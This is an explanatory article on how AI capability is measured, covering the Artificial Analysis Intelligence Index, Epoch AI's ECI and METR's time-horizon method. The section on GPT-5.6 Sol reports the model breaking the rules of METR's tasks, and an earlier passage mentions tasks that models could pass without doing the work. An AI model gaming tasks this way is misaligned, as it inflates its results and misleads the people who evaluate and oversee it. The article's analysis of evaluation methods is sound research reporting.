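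| 6 August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

A chart of these scores would show AI getting worse twice in five months. The May figure comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the board, which also listed GPT-5.5 at 60. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 55 on version 4.1. Both models lost five points in about two weeks, although neither had changed. Version 4.1 had replaced two tests, upgraded a third, dropped a fourth and raised the weight of multi-step tasks from 25% to 34%.

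Small updates disrupt the index much less than large ones. When version 4.1.1 introduced new AI graders, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that scores rose slightly and the ranking hardly changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait.

Older models are also a problem, because somebody has to run the new tests on them. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI trends, switched from the index to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the index had re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka now stores the date and version with every score in an online gallery of models.

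Artificial Analysis has reached a similar conclusion. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale for comparing models released years apart. The Progress Index uses item response theory, the method that Epoch adapted for the ECI. Artificial Analysis now uses this index for the charts over time in its *AI Trends*, but still ranks current models by the weighted average.

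### Capability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory comes from educational testing. If one class sits an easy exam and another a hard one, the percentages are not comparable. The theory treats every result as the outcome of a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and estimates both together. Epoch treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

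performance(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m - D_b)) = 1/(1 + e^(-α_b (C_m - D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model behind Arena's ratings, except that each model is matched against a benchmark instead of another model.

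Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

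The last row follows from the equation. The logistic curve reaches 80% when α_b (C_m - D_b) equals ln 4, or 1.386, and 20% when it equals -1.386. The distance in C_m between these two points is therefore 2.77/α_b, which is 35 points for a slope of 0.08 and 13 for a slope of 0.21. The slope is steep when a test's tasks are all about equally hard, because models that can do one task can soon do nearly all of them, and shallow when the test has a wide mix of easy and hard tasks.

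ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating two models with ECI scores near 145, but it covers a much narrower range of scores. If progress continues at 14 ECI points a year, frontier models go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. Comparing percentage-point gains on two benchmarks is therefore a poor way to judge which ability improved more.

### How shared models link old and new tests

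The ECI can compare models that have no test in common by linking them through models that took more than one test. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on A, a middle one scores 88% on A and 12% on B, and a new one scores 50% on B. With this slope, a score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% means it is 20 points higher, and 12% means it is 20 points lower. The middle model is therefore 20 points above A and 20 points below B, which makes B 40 points harder than A and puts the new model 40 points above the old one.

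In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and scores are noisy, so the method needs many such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or about seven scores per model. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two DeepMind researchers are among its authors, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index, which now covers 41 benchmarks.

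The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where large differences in capability hardly change the score. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. If so, the first model to do well on a new one may get too high a capability estimate, which would fall as more results arrive.

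The equation does not determine the scale's zero or the size of a point. The size is arbitrary because the predicted scores stay the same if all capabilities and difficulties are divided by ten and all slopes are multiplied by ten. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. It chose these two values only to put the scores in a convenient range. The paper had tied its scale to an older benchmark, WinoGrande, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65.

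The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the ECI, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Classical item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but the ECI uses a model's average score on each benchmark because many publishers release nothing else. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

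### What the Bayesian fit adds, and which models are missing

Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values that best fit the observed scores. In 2026 Epoch replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Each set contains a value for every model, so the share of sets in which one model has a higher value than another estimates the probability that the first model is more capable.

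The published ECI is the average over these sets, with a 90% interval. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. It uses no release dates, company names or computing budgets, so the upward trend in the scores doesn't come from assuming that newer or larger models are better.

The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch fixes their values in every set. The other intervals show a model's position relative to the anchors. Any error in the estimated gap between the anchors changes the size of a point, which matters more for models far above GPT-5. If the gap were 10% wider than estimated, a model at 174 would belong at about 172.

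Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% once all benchmarks are on a common scale from 0 to 1. Scores near the ends carry much less information. Under the fit's noise formula, a score of 98% locates a model's capability about 3.6 times less precisely than a score of 50% on the same benchmark. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones. The rule excludes new models with few results and models that fail nearly everything. It would also exclude a future model that scored above 90% on almost every test, so the index can continue only if people keep writing harder benchmarks.

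Specialised models can qualify and get a low ECI despite being very good in their own field. The fit can't include tests that produce ratings instead of scores between 0 and 1, such as Arena's web development board.

The intervals around these scores are wide compared with the gaps between competing models. A dataset from Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That is almost 7 points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate. Epoch also refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so an old model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

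### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI puts the ECI frontier's rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. The frontier rises when a new model takes first place, which now happens more often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

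*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 by definition. A rise of 14 points a year from there would give about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out 15 months later. Fable 5.2 was therefore 6 points, or about five months, ahead of that pace.

That calculation is only an illustration, because it draws a line through one model. If GPT-5 was itself 3 points below the general trend, half of the surprise disappears. A line from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 rises by 19 points a year, which is considerably steeper than Epoch's estimate. But it starts from a model chosen as an anchor and ends at a record, and a different pair of models would give a different slope. One score 6 points above a line is weak evidence that progress has sped up, particularly when a model's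 interval can be that wide. (Epoch does find an earlier acceleration, in 2024, using formal tests.)

The original paper reported growth of 0.55 units a year on its own scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It equals between 13 and 16 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. The paper's figure covers a longer period and uses the older fit, so the close match with 14 may be partly luck.

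Ho and colleagues also linked the scale to METR's time horizon. Across the models with both measures, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The paper's main text converts a gain of 0.55 units a year into a doubling time of around five months, although its formula gives about four. When Epoch launched the ECI, the rule of thumb was that the time horizon doubled with each 5-point gain. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

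Some estimates derived from the scale are much less certain than the scale itself. The paper estimated how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. It assumed that capability rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. With an average k of 0.168 and software raising capability by 0.297 units a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families, and the overall range for the yearly reduction was from none to 50-fold.

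### Is there a single ability?

The equation gives each model a single capability value, so a model that beats another at programming should also beat it at geography. This works surprisingly well overall. When Ho and colleagues compared real scores with those their fit predicted, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25.

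Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested the assumption with principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA, so it looks like a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

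The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and difficult mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness". It was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it fits Anthropic's focus on programming agents. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark about recognising places in photographs.

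The first component may be large because a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything, or because AI companies work on many separate abilities at once, since their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's effort on programming apparently did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

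The size of the first component probably overstates how general ability is. Epoch AI notes that correlations rise when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at both programming and geography, and would do so even if the two skills were unrelated. The analysis also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. In comparisons between current models, a second dimension could matter more than its share of the variance suggests.

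A single scale works much less well for comparing AI models with people. Most people solve ARC-AGI's puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. Researchers have therefore extended the index to four abilities and added results from groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The resulting abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and performance on a group of older question-answering tests.

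By late summer 2026, the best AI models scored above every human group on the scientific axis. They had probably passed average adults on abstract puzzles but were still behind experts, and they were roughly level with skilled generalists on long tasks. Humans led on the older tests, but only because nobody had run recent models on them.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version. However, only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities. The runs gave consistent abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The assumption about model families is reasonable, but it makes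 this version less suitable for measuring progress because it presupposes some progress. Epoch's own, simpler solution is to publish separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and computer security alongside the general one.

### Are all ECI points the same size?

Epoch says that a jump from 100 to 110 on its index should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the scale has equal steps only because Epoch assumed a logistic curve. On every benchmark, this curve makes a rise in score from 27% to 50% count for about as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores equally well and would space the models differently.

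Lewis concedes that this makes little difference to the broad picture. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a model's rank, so a chart of ranks would look similar. The more serious objection is that people usually write new benchmarks to be just hard enough for current and upcoming models. If ability were levelling off while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of difficulty, the frontier could still appear to rise in a straight line. The ECI can detect this in principle, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but only if the curve has the same shape for all of them, and real benchmarks follow that shape more or less closely.

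This weakens claims about whether progress is steady or changing speed more than claims about how models rank. Fable 5.2 very probably does better than GPT-5 on hard benchmarks. But whether the 24 points between them represent more improvement than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 depends partly on the curve.

### Leaked questions and tuned models

Leaked test questions can inflate the scores that both indices combine. Language models are trained on much of the public internet, including many benchmarks and their answers. Suppose a leak lifts a model's score on one test from 60% to 80%. Based on that test alone, the equation would raise the model's estimated capability by 12 points if the test had WeirdML's slope, or by 5 if it had ARC-AGI's. If that test and seven others counted equally, the 12-point rise would add only about 1.5 points to the final ECI, or roughly six weeks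 of progress.

Contamination that helps all models equally does little harm to the ECI, because the fit estimates a lower difficulty for the benchmark. Contamination distorts the trend if it grows over time, and the rankings if some companies have more of it than others.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a statistical method similar to the ECI's, and then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks that an audit had flagged for contamination. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed enough to shift the estimated rate of decline in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Zhu did not test the ECI, but its growth rate also depends on the distances between models, so removing suspect benchmarks could change that rate even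 if the ranking stayed almost the same.

Companies can also train models for a well-known benchmark without seeing its questions, for example by training them on many similar problems. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI would understate how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models.

Private tests are the usual defence. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that uses secret questions or answers from 20% to 40% in September 2026 and to 60% in October. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model was wider in version 5, perhaps because the new tests are harder in ways that favour the strongest models. The wider gap would also fit the idea that open-weight models had gained more from public tests, but the results on individual tests make this less convincing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro,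 which Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight although its parameters were not yet out, trailed by 27 points on the secret physics questions, but by 31 on HLE-Diamond and 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private.

### Effort settings, test software and self-reported scores

A model's effort setting has had a larger effect on its score as the tests have become harder. Between versions 4.3 and 5 of the Intelligence Index, the difference between lowest and highest effort grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Epoch publishes one ECI per model, using the model's best score on each benchmark. The ECI therefore mostly describes what models can do at high effort, and part of its rise since 2024 comes from models that do more work on each answer. Taking the best of several runs also favours models tested at many settings, because one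 of the runs may have been lucky.

The software used to run a test also affects results. Artificial Analysis once allowed 60 seconds to check each program in SciCode, a scientific programming test, and failed some correct programs because they were slow. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models. An older command-line test stopped models after 100 steps, while its replacement allowed 250. The firm avoids some of these problems by testing all models under the same conditions, except that it lets reasoning models write as much as their makers permit and limits the others to 16,384 tokens.

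Epoch has less control over test conditions because it combines its own tests with results from elsewhere. Its own tests use a consistent set-up, but in the external data, two models may have been tested on the same benchmark with different instructions, tools or limits. The Bayesian fit can treat such a benchmark as noisy, but it can't correct for an advantage that always goes to the same company's models.

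Some external scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which are published even when they are unfavourable. This works best for recent models. To extend the scale, Epoch added older benchmarks with scores from developers' own reports, so the early part of the series relies more on results that the companies selected. If those results were too favourable to the older models, the ECI would understate progress since then.

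## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

An ECI score of 150 has no meaning outside the index, because Epoch chose the number. METR's time horizon is in minutes and hours, which makes it easier to understand but also easier to misread. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. When METR (2025) launched the measure, it explained that task length seemed sensible to use because AI agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the individual steps. Leading models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely succeeded at tasks that took more than four hours.

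### Timing the people and testing the models

METR's tasks come from three collections. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, HCAST is a larger set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the third collection is a group of short software tasks.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, receive the same instructions as the models and work as quickly as they can. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's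 estimate.

METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs each of the main tasks six times. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for reading a horizon off this curve, which is equivalent to

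P(success on a task of length t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimates h and β separately for each model, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. For the margin of error, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve each time. (Until 3 March 2026 the fit also contained a penalty term by mistake, and METR corrected its published horizons when it removed the term.)

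### A small example

Suppose a hypothetical model attempts five tasks six times each.

| Human time | Successful runs | Observed success | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 of 6 | 100% | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 5 of 6 | 83% | 90% |
| 64 minutes | 4 of 6 | 67% | 64% |
| 256 minutes | 2 of 6 | 33% | 25% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 of 6 | 0% | 6% |

These results are most probable when h = 103 minutes and β = 1.21. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore 1 hour 43 minutes, although no task in the set was exactly that long. Its 80% time horizon is 103 × (1/4)^(1/1.21), or about 33 minutes. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(-1.21), or 0.43.

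Suppose one of the six runs on the longest task had succeeded. The 50% horizon would rise from 103 minutes to 136, but the 80% horizon would fall from 33 minutes to 30. The extra success flattens the fitted curve, which raises its predictions for long tasks and lowers them for short ones. Changing one run out of 30 therefore raises the headline 50% figure by a third, while making the model look slightly less reliable even though it did better. METR's real suite is much larger, so one run matters less there, but estimates for the strongest models still depend on a handful of long tasks. METR has also tested a version in which all models' curves share one slope, which rules out such reversals. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did on nearly every measure.

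### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI model can do, based on how long the task takes people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent could also run for weeks without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

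A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

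The people METR times are also new to the work. A professional who knows a project well can often do in minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From seven months to four

The March 2025 estimates covered models from 2019 onwards and showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper's NeurIPS conference version, estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and added that the trend might have accelerated.

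In January 2026 METR replaced its tasks and testing software and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, a check contained errors or a model could pass without doing the work. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161). The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold a year.

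No model had changed, but many of their horizons had:

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | -35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | -57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
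| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The first GPT-4 came out 986 days before Claude Opus 4.5. On the old tasks, the horizon doubled 5.7 times between them, or once every 172 days. On the new tasks, it doubled 6.5 times, or once every 151 days. About four-fifths of the difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, so much of the apparent speed-up is due to a lower starting point rather than new evidence about recent models.

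METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them, but it considers the new suite better overall. Changing the testing software affected the estimates less than adding the tasks did, although the effect on individual models was not negligible. On the old tasks alone, the new software changed GPT-4o's estimate from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, both well within their margins of error.

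The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, compared with six of the 14 in the old suite. The extra tasks narrowed the estimates, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its central value to 2.3 times. But those limits were calculated by randomly resampling tasks and runs, which assumes every task's length is known exactly, so they don't account for the possibility that the experts' guesses for long tasks were too high or too low.

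### The November 2026 update

METR updated its time-horizon chart again on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already well above the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January for the best model at the end of the year.

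A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The longer tasks therefore show no obvious slowdown. They are not evidence of further acceleration either, especially because the previous change of tasks itself moved the doubling time by about a fifth.

Kinniment and colleagues also included METR's own capability index, the MCI, in the update. An index can be useful where the time horizon is weakest, because in principle it can compare models on tasks that nobody has timed. But it doesn't express results in hours and minutes, which made the time horizon easy to understand.

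METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings suggest that the best designs were close to useful and that the models were improving. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

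One likely reason for the gap is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, but is harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as with choosing a research direction. METR's main suite also needs automatic checks, so it consists of the kind of work this training improves most. There is no doubling time yet for judgement to compare with the 3.6 months, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

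### When the tasks are too short

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By spring 2026, it had very few tasks long enough for this. It estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. At a doubling every 131 days, going from 8.5 to 55 hours would take almost a year. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

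A month later, METR assessed the next model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not set a limit from the tests. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends, evidence from Anthropic, and its own observations that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

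The doubling time also becomes unreliable if the suite is too easy. When a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate by many hours. Leaving such models out would bias the trend differently, because it would stop at the last model weak enough to measure. In August 2026, METR's page listed no horizon for several notable recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, since it doesn't have the staff to test them all.

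Early in the year, Cotra doubted that METR could create similar software tasks fast enough to keep up with the models through December. The November suite shows that METR could do so for a while, but each extension takes more work than the last. To get a reliable time for a week-long task, METR needs several people to spend a week each on it, and some of them will fail.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

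OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold, so its time horizon depends mainly on how METR counts the rule-breaking runs.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
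| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | No reliable estimate |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. When METR left the runs out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the upper limit is more than five working years.

Counting the runs as successes would clearly be wrong if the aim is to measure how well a model does the intended work. The usual method, counting them as failures, gives a cautious figure for what the model demonstrated but may understate what it could do, because a model that broke the rules might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also noted that the scaffold's prompts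 and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so part of the result may reflect the test rather than the model.

### Is every tenfold increase the same?

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 on METR's chart is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look equally large. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a person.

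METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. The fitted curve was close to straight for very short tasks and for long ones, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly more difficult for an AI.

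A flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well as a line, so they also tested predictions on unseen data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. The new versions had smaller prediction errors than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

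The finding weakens the evidence for the trend less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. By forcing a straight line through the flat region, METR seems to have produced a good chart of ability whose labels in minutes are wrong for some older models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. METR's method does not build in that growth, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

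The result is an example of Lewis's argument against every measure of AI capability, that equal steps on the scale need not be equal improvements. For software tasks, the steps look roughly equal above 30 minutes, where the best models have been since early 2025. No one knows whether this continues for tasks of a week or more. If difficulty again barely rises with task length there, horizons could multiply with little real improvement, and if it rises steeply, steady progress would look like a halt.

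METR's particular formula seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared its formula with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a person needs. The two gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper warns against treating such horizons as fixed properties of a model, since they depend on the tasks, the people who supply the times and the mix of attempts.

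### How errors in the human times matter

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human times affect the models' time horizons. METR treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from one or two successful attempts or from a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because the people who gave up or got the task wrong would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

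The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error in task times affects the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between any two models stays the same.

ErnestScribbler identified one such error that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. Recent models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would then look worse than they should, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate. The expert guesses for tasks of eight hours or more could introduce an error in either direction. The claim that a model has a horizon of exactly 11 hours is therefore much less well supported than the claim that horizons have been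 doubling every few months.

### Other kinds of work, and answers without reasoning

METR's main chart covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and a colleague at METR extended the method to nine benchmarks in areas including science, mathematics, computer use, robotics and self-driving cars. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. METR describes these rates as generally similar to its original estimate of seven months, which is fair for the middle of the range, but annual growth varies from 1.6-fold at the slowest rate to 28-fold at the fastest.

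The horizons differed even more between kinds of task, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model can have a horizon of hours in programming but only minutes in operating a computer through its screen, so "AI's time horizon" means little unless the kind of task is specified.

For some kinds of work, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long film, but a question about it may be easy. They also cite a 2026 study that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a horizon for such tasks, but a rise from 10 minutes to an hour would be weak evidence of what the model had learned to do.

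The trend also depends on whether models are allowed to write out their reasoning. A paper from June 2026 found a doubling time of 373 days for models that had to answer without doing so. That is slightly less than a doubling a year, compared with about 10-fold annual growth at METR's latest rate. The ECI shows a similar but smaller contrast, and reasoning models account for most of its recent rise. Much of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from models making better use of long written reasoning, and less from improvement in what they can do without it. The comparison can't give an exact split, because tasks that people can answer without notes are seldom like those that make up most of METR's suite.

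### The critics and METR's answers

Critics object most often to what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share it to suggest, or claim outright, that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because METR's tasks cover few fields, assume no prior knowledge of a project and have clear instructions and checkable results. Most jobs also involve working with other people. None of METR's earlier tasks required a conversation with a person partway through, and almost every real three-year project is a collaboration, so a three-year horizon has no agreed meaning.

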